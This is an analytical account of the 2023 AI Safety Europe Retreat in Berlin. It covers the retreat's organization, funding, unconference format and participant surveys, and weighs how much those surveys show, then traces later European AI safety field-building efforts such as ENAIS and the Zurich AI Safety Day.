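# The AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 in Berlin: the organizers' retrospective

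## What the retreat was for and who came

The AI Safety Europe Retreat (AISER) brought 67 people to Berlin from 30 March to 2 April 2023. All of them worked, or meant to work, on making artificial intelligence safe. Magdalena Wache, at the time an independent researcher on the technical side of the subject, organized it with Carolin Basilowski, who went on to lead the team behind EAGx Berlin, a regional conference of the effective altruism movement. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many of them regard advanced AI as one of the largest risks of the century.)

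*AISER*, Basilowski and Wache's event listing on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the venue as the Gästehaus Schwanenwerder, a guesthouse about two hours from Berlin Airport by public transport. The retreat ran from Thursday evening to noon on Sunday, so its "three days" were two full days plus an evening and a morning.

Most public knowledge of the event comes from *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (Wache, 2023), a short post published on 14 April, twelve days after the participants left. Wache added the results of a follow-up survey in the comments on 9 August 2023 and was still answering readers' questions there in March 2024. The only long account from outside the organizing team is *What I learned at the AI Safety Europe Retreat*, by a participant who was new to the field. It puts attendance at around 70, close to Wache's 67. The organizers are reliable sources for simple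 facts like these, but they have a stake in whether the weekend is judged worth holding.

A note at the top of Basilowski and Wache's announcement links to the retrospective and is dated "April 2022", almost a year before the retreat took place. This is evidently a slip for April 2023.

### The field in early 2023

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing harm. CERTAIN, a European research center, traces such harm to technical limitations, misuse, or a mismatch between what a system does and what people want from it. Many of the people who came to Berlin worked on the third problem, which is called alignment. Technical researchers study how to train AI systems, how to find out what goes on inside them, and how a much more capable system might behave.

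AI governance is about the rules and institutions around the technology. In spring 2023, the obvious European example was the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal and came up at the retreat. According to *What I learned at the AI Safety Europe Retreat*, it was still unclear how anyone would audit high-risk systems, and the law would apply only once a company put a product into use.

Field-building means bringing people into the field and connecting them with one another, rather than doing the research. People who start university reading groups or organize retreats are field-builders.

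Wache published her retrospective on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, which people use for research, announcements and write-ups of events. The forum's *Workshops / Retreats / Summits* topic page lists it next to a handover document from a retreat at Yale and a case study of a retreat for British university organizers. Such posts are mostly notes from one organizer to the next, which explains why Wache's is short and practical and has no formal evaluation.

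The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker within EA Funds that specialized in small and speculative projects, funded the retreat. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, or around $42,000 each. The fund's managers recall in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that few others were funding AI safety work when it began. They announced its closure in August 2026. Organizers seeking money for a similar retreat today could apply to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which supports field-building, among other things.

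The LTFF was also paying Wache a stipend of $62,040 for nine months of part-time research, decided in October 2022, according to *April 2023*, the fund's report on sixteen months of grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Such overlaps were common in a field this small. The report also lists grants to three of the training programs that the retreat's participants came from.

Wache names seven of those programs, which give a good idea of who attended. The best known is SERI MATS, now called MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Wache was one of its scholars. According to MATS, everyone in the cohort that began in November 2022 started with six weeks of online training at 10 to 20 hours a week. Selected scholars then spent two months in Berkeley, California, working full time on a research project and meeting a mentor for an hour or two each week. The LTFF offered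 $6,000 for finishing the first stage and $16,000 for the second. The ideal applicant already had some technical research experience and knew the field about as well as someone who had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course that people often take in local reading groups. MATS still runs, and in autumn 2026 it added a track for people who want to found organizations or build the field.

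The other six varied a lot in how much they asked of people:

- AI Safety Camp is an online program in which teams spend three months on projects chosen in advance.
- SPAR began as a joint effort of groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford. SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* describes how it matched students around the world with advisors for guided projects.
- PIBBSS is a summer fellowship. In 2023, by the account in PIBBSS's *Retrospective*, its 18 fellows worked remotely for the first half and from a shared office in Prague for the second.
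- MLSS, or ML Safety Scholars, taught students machine learning and the safety problems that come with it.
- SERI SRF was the summer research fellowship of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which also helped to start MATS.
- Refine, at the London company Conjecture, was an incubator for people with new approaches to alignment.

### Why hold it in Europe

The announcement asked for people based in Europe but gave no other reason for holding a European event. In the retrospective, Wache explains that the San Francisco Bay Area is a hub, while people who work on AI safety in continental Europe are scattered across many places. She writes that she knew many of them personally before the retreat, but that it felt to her like a European community only afterwards. The newcomer's account describes much the same feeling.

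Someone from a mid-sized Dutch city who got into the second stage of SERI MATS, for example, spent two months in Berkeley surrounded by people with the same interests, and then might fly home to a place with two or three of them, or none. This is a plausible explanation for why the distances bothered Wache, though she does not make this argument herself, and nobody seems to have measured how isolated European researchers were in 2023.

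In March 2024 a commenter, carmenmedina, asked why established researchers would travel to Germany to spend a weekend with a lot of juniors, whose ideas might well be obvious or bad. Such researchers presumably have contacts already, or can easily make them in London.

Wache replied that most new contacts make little difference, but a few make a great deal. She gave the hypothetical example of a researcher who knows 200 people in the field and could still gain from meeting ten more if one turned out to be the right collaborator. She added that meeting someone remotely takes an introduction and a call, and people feel they need a reason to call. At an event, they can walk over and start talking, then leave if the conversation isn't useful. She also said she had found nobody at the retreat too junior to be interesting.

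Only the point about effort supports a retreat in particular, because video calls are awkward to arrange and a retreat brings people together in one place. The value of new contacts supports any kind of networking, including a weekly video call. The remark about juniors is weaker evidence, since Wache was speaking for herself and not for the senior researchers the reader had in mind. Still, carmenmedina, who had assumed that experienced people would avoid beginners in a field with too few mentors, came away more favorable to the idea.

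The UK was one of the three countries that sent the most participants, which slightly weakens Wache's point about scattered people, since that point concerns the continent. For researchers who already had colleagues in London, the retreat cannot have been their first experience of community, but it would have been a way to meet the Germans and the Dutch.

### What the organizers set out to do

Basilowski and Wache invited 40 to 80 people based in Europe who worked on AI safety or intended to. They promised a "participant-driven" unconference, with attendees providing the sessions: talks on their own projects, discussions of research agendas, and groups that would try to solve a particular problem. According to the retrospective, the purpose was "to learn, connect, and make progress on AI safety."

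The only number here is the headcount. The retreat had 67 participants, within the range of 40 to 80, and was full by 9 January, eighty days before it began. The range looks like a planning figure, of the kind needed to book a guesthouse. The attendance shows that people wanted to come, but it doesn't measure what they got out of the retreat.

Neither text sets a checkable target, such as a number of new contacts per person or of joint projects still active after six months, so we can't say whether the retreat met its goals. Anyone who wants to judge it has to use a standard from elsewhere, and will be choosing that standard already knowing the results.

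The organizers could easily have written down a target for learning and connecting. They asked about new contacts in the exit feedback form, but had not published beforehand what answer they would have found disappointing. An organizer who copies the retreat could set and publish a target in an afternoon, at no cost.

Even with a generous evaluation budget, the organizers could not have measured how much the retreat advanced AI safety, because a weekend is short and the field had no settled view of what counted as progress. *What I learned at the AI Safety Europe Retreat* describes people speaking with such conviction about their technical approaches that the approaches sounded well established. A later search traced many of them to a blog post or research agenda that was at most three years old and that nobody had yet investigated thoroughly. At most, the organizers could have tracked whether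 people started work they would not otherwise have done, which requires estimating what would have happened without the retreat.

The retreat invited both people who work in the field and people who hope to enter it, and these groups want different things from a weekend. A student may be happy to leave with a clearer idea of which program to apply to, while a researcher in her third year of independent work probably wants a collaborator, or someone to tell her that her project is a dead end. If the retreat served one group well and the other badly, a single average over both would hide the difference.

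### The participants

About half of the participants had jobs and half were students, Wache reports. Most focused on technical research, though many worked on governance or field-building. Many had completed one of the seven training programs or were in one at the time. Of the 67 participants, 66 were based in Europe, mostly in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. The other proportions are rough because Wache put the detailed breakdowns into charts and gave no percentages in the text.

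Wache's first figure describes career stage, though carmenmedina took it to mean that half of those present were established AI safety researchers. The attendees with jobs may have included software engineers hoping to switch fields, and some of the students may already have been doing alignment research. The participant's account describes most attendees as actively working on technical AI safety, and gives SERI MATS scholars and independent researchers living on grants as examples. This is consistent with Wache's description if a fair number of the students were also researchers.

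The retreat seems to have had few complete outsiders. The participant who wrote an account of it had written an undergraduate thesis on the robustness and formal verification of AI and had just finished AGI Safety Fundamentals with a university reading group, but still felt like perhaps the least initiated person there. If that impression was right, even the least initiated attendees had roughly the level of knowledge that SERI MATS wanted from its applicants.

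The recruitment process may partly explain this. Basilowski and Wache advertised on the EA Forum and LessWrong, whose readers already take the risks of advanced AI seriously. They reviewed applications as they arrived and told people that applying early improved their chances, which favored those who follow such sites closely. An academic working on the reliability of neural networks, with no ties to effective altruism, could easily have missed the announcement until the places were gone. The organizers may also have invited people by other routes, and they never published a list of who applied. But the participant noticed a strong effective altruist flavor in the event's structure and the attendees' opinions, as one would expect from this kind of recruiting.

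According to Wache's summary, most of the 67 attendees came from three countries in northwestern Europe, so only a minority can have come from the south and east. This is consistent with the participant's account of meeting people from all over the continent. Berlin is a short trip for Germans and an easy one for the Dutch, and the organizers had only a limited budget for other people's fares. The retrospective does not count Europe's AI safety researchers, so it is unclear whether the mix reflected where they lived in 2023 or mainly who could get to Berlin cheaply.

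## How the retreat was run, what it cost and what the organizers would change

### Admission

Basilowski and Wache admitted people on a rolling basis and closed the application form once they had enough participants. From early January 2023, latecomers could only leave an email address in case there was another retreat.

Wache gives two reasons for closing early. Space was limited, and she wanted to avoid the downsides of rejecting people who were a good fit. She doesn't say what those downsides are, but they presumably include the time people spend on an application that cannot succeed and the discouragement afterwards. A newcomer to a small field may well take a rejection as a sign that they should leave it.

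But closing applications early doesn't create extra places. A suitable person who found the announcement in mid-January missed the retreat just as if they had been rejected, although they were spared the work of applying. The organizers also chose only among people who had applied by early January. With a single deadline, they could have compared everyone at once, but they would have had to reject more applicants, and people who needed to plan a trip to Berlin would have waited longer for an answer.

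Wache thinks about 50 more qualified people would have applied if the form had stayed open. Added to the 67 who came, that makes around 117 suitable people, or seven for every four places. The 50 is a guess, and she doesn't say how she arrived at it. Some of those people would have dropped out, as people do from free events. Still, the retreat filled up almost three months ahead, so there was probably a good deal of unmet demand.

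She would make the retreat larger next time, but doesn't say by how much. AISER was already large for its kind. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2024), a charity that supports effective altruism groups, tells organizers to expect 15 to 25 people at a university group's retreat and 25 to 50 or more at a city or national one.

She would also approach AI safety institutions directly, to raise the share of senior people. Asya Bergal, one of the LTFF's managers, had a similar view of what makes retreats work. In a fund report written with colleagues, she explains why she backed an event for the winners of an alignment research contest, where participants would lead most of the program and professional researchers would visit. She writes that retreats have a strong track record of getting people more involved, especially when they include contact with professionals. She gives no figures, so this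 is a funder's impression, though she had seen a lot of applications.

This kind of outreach is hard to combine with rolling admission. Senior people tend to be busy and may not reply until early applicants have taken all the beds. An organizer who wants senior people to come would probably have to reserve some places for them.

### Venue and money

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) covered the costs, and participants attended for free. They slept in shared rooms by default, with a limited number of single rooms available, and those who needed help with travel costs could get some money for it. Free entry must have made it much easier for the students to decide to come.

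Wache would change this part of the retreat the most, by selling tickets and paying for a better venue with more single and double rooms. Neither she nor *What I learned at the AI Safety Europe Retreat* reports any complaints about the dormitories. That account describes the food, accommodation and spaces for talks as well organized, so that people could concentrate on each other, and praises the location on the edge of Berlin for one-to-one walks. It reflects only one newcomer's experience, but it suggests that a cheap guesthouse is good enough for a first retreat, and that better rooms matter more for attracting the senior people Wache wants, some of whom will not share a dormitory with strangers.

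Organizers who can't afford better rooms can still use simple touches to make a cheaper venue feel homely, as *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats* recommends. It reviews retreats funded by the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Selling tickets would help pay for all this and make a retreat less dependent on a single funder, which was risky at the time. Bergal and colleagues report that the LTFF became stricter at the end of 2022 because less money was available for projects of this kind. Under its new standard, the fund would have turned down 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

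Students and people between grants would find a ticket hardest to afford. Discounts for those who ask would help, but would lose some revenue and create some awkwardness. Charging would also reduce the demand that Wache hopes to meet, since her estimate of 50 more applicants was for a free event. She doesn't suggest a ticket price.

The organizers also did not publish a budget, which is the biggest gap for anyone who wants to judge whether the retreat was worth its money. The LTFF's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, the obvious place to look, has no named entry for the retreat. Wache's name appears there once, next to a $62,040 research stipend unrelated to the retreat's cost.

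The fund may have left the grant out of its report. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the LTFF not to report on their grants publicly. The report also lists dozens of grants to anonymous recipients, but none of the descriptions mentions a retreat.

Grants for similar events in the same report vary too much per person to give a reliable estimate of the Berlin retreat's cost. The LTFF gave $110,000 for a four-day summer school on AI alignment in Prague, planned for 150 people, or about $733 each. It gave $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan, where the company Conjecture planned to bring around 40 researchers together, or about $1,820 each. It gave $2,540 for a retreat of two or three days on mind enhancement, with 20 to 30 people, or between $85 and $127 each.

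If AISER had cost as much per person as these events, the total for 67 people would have been about $122,000 at the Japanese rate, about $49,000 at the Prague rate and under $6,000 at the lowest rate. The highest total is more than twenty times the lowest, so these figures are no use as an estimate of AISER's cost.

Differences in travel and group size help explain the spread. Half of Conjecture's planned invitees were alignment researchers from the US and the UK, who had to travel to Japan, while nearly everyone at AISER already lived in Europe. The Prague event was a summer school for more than twice as many people. The headcounts are also planned numbers, and a grant may differ from an event's cost because the event may have other income or spend less than it received.

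Matthew Gray, who evaluated a $10,000 LTFF grant for a research retreat on decision theory and related questions, called such events "quite productive and quite cheap", because the fund only has to pay for travel and housing. AISER had a similar structure, since participants supplied the program. But this accounting leaves out the organizers' time, and Wache doesn't say how many hours she and Basilowski worked or whether they were paid.

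A new organizer may do best to ask her. In the retrospective she offers to support anyone who wants to run a similar retreat.

### The program

Wache would keep the unconference format. Budd, Dinkel and colleagues trace such meetings back to 1985 in *Ten Simple Rules for Organizing an Unconference* (2015). They observe that the most stimulating discussions at academic conferences usually happen in the coffee breaks, and recommend the format to organizers who mainly want people to talk to each other. They think a traditional conference can be better for formal teaching or a large audience.

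Participants prepared their contributions before they came. At the venue, the organizers put up an empty schedule, and participants added their sessions at the times and places they preferred. Several sessions ran in parallel, usually with 10 to 20 people in each, which would mean roughly three to seven sessions at once if all 67 participants attended one.

Unconferences appeal to organizers mainly because other people do much of the work. The Centre for Effective Altruism notes that they typically take less time to run than other retreats. Wache adds that sharing the preparation produced more content overall, and that she learned far more that was relevant to her than she would have from a single track. The groups were also small enough for people to interrupt.

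When sessions run in parallel, everyone misses most of the program, and at a larger retreat they would miss even more. With 117 people in groups of the same size, each slot would have six to twelve sessions, each needing its own room or quiet corner. A larger retreat could still work, since Budd and colleagues mention a successful unconference with 500 participants, but its organizers would have to choose the size and the venue together.

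Wache also likes the format because it has no "speaker-participant divide". She argues that when an event labels some people as speakers, the others defer to them and keep quiet when something seems wrong or confusing, and that it is easier to disagree when everyone can contribute. Budd and colleagues make a similar argument against lectures, in which a senior person typically talks and many others listen. They wrote their article with organizers and participants of many meetings in the format Wache favors, so it draws on wide experience, but mostly from people who already liked the format. Neither they nor Wache compared how often people speak up at the two kinds of event.

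If she is right about deference, though, her plan to bring in more senior people could weaken the effect, because participants will know who runs a well-known research team even if that person isn't listed as a speaker.

The organizers reserved a few slots for one-to-ones, private conversations between two participants, and told people to prioritize these over the sessions. Many participants later called them the most valuable part of the retreat. Reserving the time makes sense because two people who want to talk would otherwise each have to miss a session, but every slot replaces several sessions in an already short program.

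Each day began with time for reflection, when participants filled in a sheet with prompts such as which confusions they most wanted to resolve and what their priority for the day was. This costs an organizer almost nothing, and when participants choose their own sessions, it gives them a reason to think about the choice before the day fills up.

The retreat also had an explicit norm that anyone could leave a session or end a conversation that wasn't the best use of their time. According to Wache, participants said in their feedback that this was really helpful.

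### Quality control

In March 2024 carmenmedina, the commenter who had wondered why senior researchers would come, also asked how the organizers had kept the quality of the content high. An expert in the field had told carmenmedina they worried that a lot of weak new AI safety research was adding noise. Carmenmedina thought that even without that problem, a persuasive talk on a poor idea might draw listeners away from better work, and social pressure could make this worse. The commenter liked unconferences in principle but was uneasy about giving up quality control, and asked whether the organizers had addressed this through their norms or their selection of participants.

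Wache replied that the organizers had encouraged participants to notice when they were confused, to ask "dumb questions", and to support others who asked them. They wanted to keep people's thinking sharp and stop them from assuming that a confident speaker must be right. She said the organizers had also asked participants to think regularly about solving the whole problem of AI safety, so that they wouldn't get lost in details, and she mentioned the morning sheets.

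She thought a high bar for sessions could do harm. She had learned a great deal from one whose leader was not an expert and had no polished presentation, because the leader knew more than she did and the group was small enough for her to ask lots of questions. Besides, people could always walk out of a session.

This is a good answer to the fear that an unconference wastes people's time. A rough session can be useful to someone who knows how to question it, and a screening committee might well have rejected the one she describes. The encouragement to ask questions also addresses the social pressure that carmenmedina had in mind.

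It doesn't deal as well with bad ideas that are persuasive. People leave sessions that bore them or that they can't follow, but they stay for a confident and exciting talk, and it may take weeks of work to find out whether the idea is any good. Wache's example also depends on her being a researcher who could tell which questions to ask, which is much harder for someone who has just finished an introductory course.

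*What I learned at the AI Safety Europe Retreat* describes roughly this problem. Its writer, a newcomer, at first mistook new and untested approaches for established ones. The newcomer attributed much of this to habits from academia and resolved to be more sceptical in future, rather than blaming the event. This is a single case, and it ended well because the newcomer checked. But the misunderstanding arose even though the retreat had all of Wache's norms in place.

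The freedom to leave sessions may work less well in practice. In a reply, carmenmedina said the practices seemed great, but recalled events for school and university students where people stayed in their seats despite such encouragement because nobody had shown them that leaving was normal. About half of the Berlin participants were students. The positive feedback suggests that some people did use the norm, though Wache doesn't say how many. Budd and colleagues advise organizers to model the behavior they want, especially at the start, which here would mean leaving a session on the first morning.

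Wache did not address the question about selection, so it is unclear whether the organizers considered the quality of applicants' research when deciding whom to admit. Her reply also covers only the weekend, while the expert was worried about the research the field produces.

An organizer who shares carmenmedina's concern could try what Budd and colleagues call a "curated unconference". Participants suggest topics beforehand, and a group of organizers openly sorts through them and builds the program. This would catch some weak sessions, but it takes more work, and the organizers would again have to judge whose ideas deserve a hearing, which nobody in a young field does very well. A simpler option would be to ask everyone presenting an approach to start by saying how old it is, who has tested it and what its critics think. That takes a minute per session, and the newcomer in Berlin would have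 learned most of what the later search turned up.

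## What participants reported and how much it shows

Basilowski and Wache asked participants for their views twice, on an exit form and in a survey four months later. Wache published summaries of both, but not the answers themselves.

### The exit form

Participants reported an average of 6.7 new connections, by a fairly demanding standard. The organizers asked how many more people in AI safety each participant would now "feel comfortable asking for a small professional favor", such as a call about research ideas, comments on a draft, or anything else that takes around half an hour. The count could therefore include old acquaintances whom the participant had not felt able to ask for help before.

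The average of 6.7 new contacts is about one in ten of the 66 other participants each person could meet. Wache doesn't say how many people filled in the form or how much their answers varied. Perhaps nearly everyone made five to eight new contacts, or perhaps a few people made twenty and many others made two or three.

The Centre for Effective Altruism asks people at its own events much the same question. In the second half of 2022, the average answer was 6.8 at seven retreats it had funded and 7.1 at five EAGx conferences, so AISER's result was typical. The retreats had about 18 people each and the conferences about 700, yet the averages hardly differ, presumably because people only have time for a limited number of real conversations in a weekend. The larger retreat that Wache wants to run probably wouldn't give each participant more contacts, though it would give them more people to choose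 from.

Eighteen people planned to contact others from the retreat for feedback, research discussions or collaboration. Nine planned to start a project, such as a post, an experiment or field-building. Many called the one-to-ones the most valuable part. Almost everyone wanted to attend a retreat like this at least once a year. That is encouraging, but these people had chosen to come and had just spent a weekend there for free. Wache did not report whether they would have paid to attend.

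A commenter asked her whether the retreat was valuable mainly for motivation or for concrete results. She listed connections, motivation, new projects and a better overview of the field, and said they were hard to rank because they were so entangled.

### The follow-up survey

Four months after the retreat, 36 of the 67 participants answered an open question about how it had affected them. Wache sorted their answers into categories and counted the answers in each. The last column of the table shows each count as a share of all 67 participants, assuming that none of the 31 who didn't answer had the same result.

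| Result | People | Share of the 36 who replied | Share of all 67 if nobody else had this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made useful connections | 26 | 72% | 39% |
| Got a better picture of the field | 13 | 36% | 19% |
| Began a research collaboration | 7 | 19% | 10% |
| Changed or confirmed their priorities | 7 | 19% | 10% |
| Gained motivation from feeling part of a community | 6 | 17% | 9% |
| Applied to SERI MATS | 5 | 14% | 7% |
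| Started a field-building project | 4 | 11% | 6% |
| Applied for funding | 4 | 11% | 6% |

One of the seven people who reconsidered their priorities quit a job to move into AI safety. Another took up a research topic they would not otherwise have pursued, and a third considered switching topics but decided not to.

Four of the five SERI MATS applicants got into the online training and two got into the in-person program. Those two are presumably among the four, since the online training came first. Of the people who applied for funding, one succeeded, one failed, and the results for the other two were unclear.

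Participants also reported smaller results. Three people wrote a post, although one of them wasn't sure the retreat was the reason, and one person started a YouTube channel. At least two took a follow-up course to AGI Safety Fundamentals. One person reported useful experimental results that they didn't think they would have got without other participants' input.

Three people said the retreat had changed little for them, but thought they had helped others. Other participants named each of them as particularly helpful, so the three seem to have been right. A question about personal impact easily misses such benefits, because helpers have little to report and the people they helped may not reply.

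Wache was most surprised by how many tangible results there were. She would have guessed that about five of the nine people with planned projects would follow through once the excitement wore off, and would have been very happy with that. Instead, she writes, more than nine people started projects. The field-building projects, posts, YouTube channel and experiment add up to nine at most, so she must be using a broad definition that probably also includes research collaborations. Because she compares only totals, it is unclear how many of the original nine did what they had planned.

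### How far to trust the counts

Seven respondents began research collaborations. They are 19% of those who replied, but only 10% of all participants if nobody else began one. People who got a lot out of the retreat were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may well be below 19%.

But 10% is probably too low. The seven were working with others from the retreat, and the figure is right only if all those partners are also among the seven. It seems more likely that some partners didn't answer the survey or didn't mention the work. The number of collaborations is also uncertain, since several of the seven may have joined the same one.

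Wache came up with the categories herself and calls them "pretty subjective". They also overlap, since the person who quit a job could be one of the SERI MATS applicants and one of the 26 with useful connections. Adding up the rows would therefore not give the number of people who benefited.

Some features of the survey lower the counts. Participants answered in a blank text field, where people mention whatever comes to mind, so more than six of the 36 might well have ticked a box marked "more motivated". Wache also left out projects and applications that people said they would have started anyway.

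But participants can't easily know what they would have done without the retreat. Someone who applied to SERI MATS in May might have seen the announcement online and applied anyway. Participants may also have given generous answers because the organizers asking them had given them a free weekend.

A comparison group would help with this. James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh (2024), from the organizing committee of EAGxAustralia 2023, surveyed attendees before that conference and again six months later, and asked the same questions of people on a mailing list who had not attended. They asked about current attitudes and recent behavior rather than what the conference had done for anyone. For example, they asked how many events people had attended and when they had last applied for a job at an effective altruism organization.

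They found almost no difference between the changes in the two groups except in donations, and they attribute that exception to the time of year when they asked. They asked respondents how many people in the effective altruism community they knew well enough to ask a favor, which is close to AISER's measure of connections. Attendees started with about 13. People report roughly seven new connections after an EAGx conference. If attendees had gained that many and kept them, their number would have risen by more than half, but it did not change significantly more than the other group's.

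This is a reason to doubt the 6.7 somewhat, but not to dismiss it. People are bad at counting their acquaintances, and one respondent reported 200 such friends the first time and 100 the second. The Centre for Effective Altruism also asked its 2022 attendees about new connections a second time, three to eight months after the events, and got about the same average.

The Australian study was also small, with about 40 people in each group. A commenter calculated that it had a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on its answer scales, and would have needed around 200 people per group for an 80% chance. Fodor and Tidmarsh think asking attendees directly probably overestimates a conference's effects, while their own method probably underestimates them, and they recommend using both.

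AISER's organizers could have tried a similar survey with any latecomers who had left an email address. Most of those people had simply been too slow, which makes them a better comparison group than people on a general mailing list. But with 67 participants, the survey could have detected only large effects. Several retreats would have to pool their results to find smaller ones.

### The value of a few good contacts

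Wache wrote in her reply to carmenmedina about established researchers that a few new contacts bring most of the value. If she is right, the average number of connections is a poor measure of a retreat's worth. In her example, one contact in ten is useful. At that rate, 6.7 connections each would mean about two valuable contacts for every three participants, and nobody could tell on the last day which ones they were.

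She added that meeting an existing contact again and getting to know them better had often made a big difference to her. The exit form would not have counted this if she was already comfortable asking that person for favors.

The same argument makes small surveys unreliable. If much of the retreat's value came from two or three people whose careers changed, the survey's results depend heavily on whether those people were among the 36 who replied. Fodor and Tidmarsh raise this problem about their own study.

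Wache did not break the results down by career stage, so they don't show whether established researchers in particular benefited. She said that she gave more advice than she received in conversations with less experienced people, and that this seemed fine to her. She doesn't say who the three people were who helped others but gained little themselves. They may have been senior, which would support carmenmedina's suspicion that established researchers have less to gain.

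### Community

Wache suspects that the vaguer effects, such as feeling part of a community, may matter more than the results she could count. She points out that people remember concrete things more easily when asked about an event's impact. Other participants told her they shared her new sense of a European community.

*Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats* provides some support for this. It concludes that most of the value of the retreats it covers came from social outcomes, especially deeper connections. The review was an internship project, and its author warns that it may have missed rare but very large benefits.

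*Against (most) community retreats (FBB #12)*, an essay on a field-building blog, takes the opposite view. Its author loves retreats but thinks deeper connections are useful only if they help people move into high-impact careers, and that larger events do this for more people at a similar cost. The essay concludes that one-day summits for 60 to 200 people would be a better use of money than the usual subsidized retreat for about 20.

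A commenter replied that retreats and conferences may work best together. A beginner who feels like an impostor might never dare to approach anyone senior at a conference, but a retreat beforehand could give them the confidence to do so. The essay's author thought there were cheaper ways to help such people. Three AISER participants said they went to EA Global in London, a much larger conference, because of the retreat, which is a small piece of evidence for the commenter's view.

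The essay's criticism also applies less to AISER than to most retreats. Basilowski and Wache brought together 67 people, about as many as a small summit, and the author says self-funded unconferences might be an exception. AISER was an unconference, but the LTFF paid for it. Without a published budget, nobody can work out what each connection cost.

### A newcomer's weekend

Thirteen people told Wache that they had a better picture of the field. *What I learned at the AI Safety Europe Retreat* illustrates what that can mean, with pages of practical advice from people at the retreat. They said that the leading companies set a very high bar for hiring and wanted new staff to contribute at once, but that most people already skilled in AI were three to six months of study away from meeting it. They also said that a PhD wasn't necessary, and that independent research was an option for those who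 could work without much structure, though they would be alone most of the time.

The newcomer also found that many people in the field strongly disliked work that makes AI more capable, especially at the largest companies. Someone planning a career in machine learning would want to know this early and might not learn it from an introductory course.

The weekend was also exhausting. Unfamiliar terms and the number of competing research agendas overwhelmed the newcomer, who had no overview to fit them into. The newcomer still found the other participants' motivation infectious, and recommended such events to people who want to find out whether AI safety is for them or who are looking for collaborators.

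An organizer could make this easier with a half-hour session on the first evening that explains the main approaches and how they relate. The survey counts don't show the problem, perhaps because people asked about a retreat's impact don't think to mention being tired and confused.

### An unconference in Melbourne

An AI safety unconference held in Melbourne later in 2023 had a similar survey response rate. It lasted five hours and drew 41 people, 20 of whom (49%) answered a feedback survey, compared with 54% for AISER's follow-up survey. However, the Melbourne organizers asked about the event itself, not its effects months later.

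Between 75% and 90% of respondents agreed with statements describing the event as respectful and inclusive. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending it 7.75 out of 10, which is decent but not outstanding. Some wanted more planned structure and more expert facilitation, and others wanted more structured networking or a way to stay in touch. The organizers found the scheduling messy and thought one or two full days would have been a better use of their effort.

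Basilowski and Wache's retreat had the longer format and the time reserved for one-to-ones that some people in Melbourne wanted. This may be part of the reason AISER's participants sound more enthusiastic, but the two teams asked different questions, so their results can't show which event was better. The Melbourne team also published what attendees wanted changed, whereas Wache gives only her own suggestions for improvement and reports no criticism from participants, though it would be surprising if 67 people had none.

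A later event in the same city had a little more structure. According to the announcement *AI Safety Unconference, Melbourne 2025* (2025), it would open with two short talks, one on technical developments and one on governance, to give everyone some shared context. The roughly 50 participants would then propose sessions and vote on them.

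## Whether the retreat was repeated and what followed in Europe

Neither organizer seems to have announced a second AISER, and nobody seems to have written one up. When Wache answered carmenmedina's questions in March 2024, almost a year after the retreat, she didn't mention plans for another. Her EA Forum profile still had nothing about one in October 2026.

Almost all the participants wanted a second retreat, and Basilowski and Wache had collected email addresses to prepare for one. The organizers have not published how many people signed up or why no second retreat followed. They may have invited people on the list to a private event, which would leave little public record. It is also unclear whether anyone took up Wache's offer to help new organizers.

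### The European Network for AI Safety

Other people were already trying to connect Europe's AI safety groups. On 22 March, eight days before the retreat began, *Announcing the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS)* (Kran, 2023) introduced an organization whose founders thought these groups had too little contact with one another. They chose to work at the European level partly because of the AI Act and partly because free travel within the Schengen area makes events easier to arrange.

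The founders of ENAIS set its launch event for 5 April, three days after the participants left Berlin. They had announced ENAIS before the retreat, so the retreat can't have led to it. They thanked nine people for their part in ENAIS, and neither Basilowski nor Wache was among them.

Kran writes that ENAIS planned a website with a map of local groups, a quarterly newsletter, a database of people and organizations, events, and one-to-one career advice. It also hoped to support coworking spaces and help independent researchers find funding. Members could run their own events under its name, which would have suited a second retreat.

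By October 2025, ENAIS's main project was AIS Collab, which coordinates AI safety courses. According to *ENAIS is looking for an Executive Director (apply by 20th October)* (gergo and ENAIS, 2025), the project had reached thousands of participants. ENAIS had also helped to start AI Safety Dublin and a Dutch network. Neither of AISER's organizers was on the staff or board that ENAIS listed.

ENAIS also has a newsletter and a directory. *There are now monthly coordination calls for European AIS field builders* invites organizers to 25-minute calls. The calls are useful for swapping news, but they give people much less chance to get acquainted than a weekend in a guesthouse.

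ENAIS has had little money. It offered its new director €25 to €40 an hour for 20 to 25 hours a week, or about €13,000 to €26,000 for the initial six-month contract. Around the start of 2026, it told local organizers that it couldn't pay the people leading its course discussions.

Local groups were short of money as well. Almost two years after AISER, Gergő (2025) announced the launch of AI Safety Berlin, a group of unfunded volunteers, in *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard*. Gergő also asked for people to help start a group in Brussels, where the EU makes much of its AI policy, in *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*. At the time, the city had no established AI safety group with paid staff.

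*Scaling AI Safety in Europe*, a 2025 essay by a field-builder in Zurich, still describes the field outside Berkeley and London as relatively scattered. The field-builder likes what ENAIS does but wants something much bigger, and suspects that too little funding and weak national organizations have held ENAIS back. This is one person's impression, but it suggests the problem Wache described in 2023 had not gone away.

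The essay also argues that AI safety needs its own events, because organizers can't easily promote an effective altruism conference to outsiders as an AI safety conference.

### The Zurich AI Safety Day

More than 200 people from across Europe attended the Zurich AI Safety Day, a ten-hour event of this kind, on 27 September 2025. A local group, Zurich AI Safety, organized it with BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. The foundation Open Philanthropy supported it financially.

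The organizers wanted to bring senior professionals and motivated newcomers into the field, connect people working on AI safety in Europe, and build momentum for more field-building in Zurich. The city has a leading technical university, ETH Zurich, and a Google DeepMind office. Many people there work on AI without any link to effective altruism, and AISER's recruiting had probably missed people like them.

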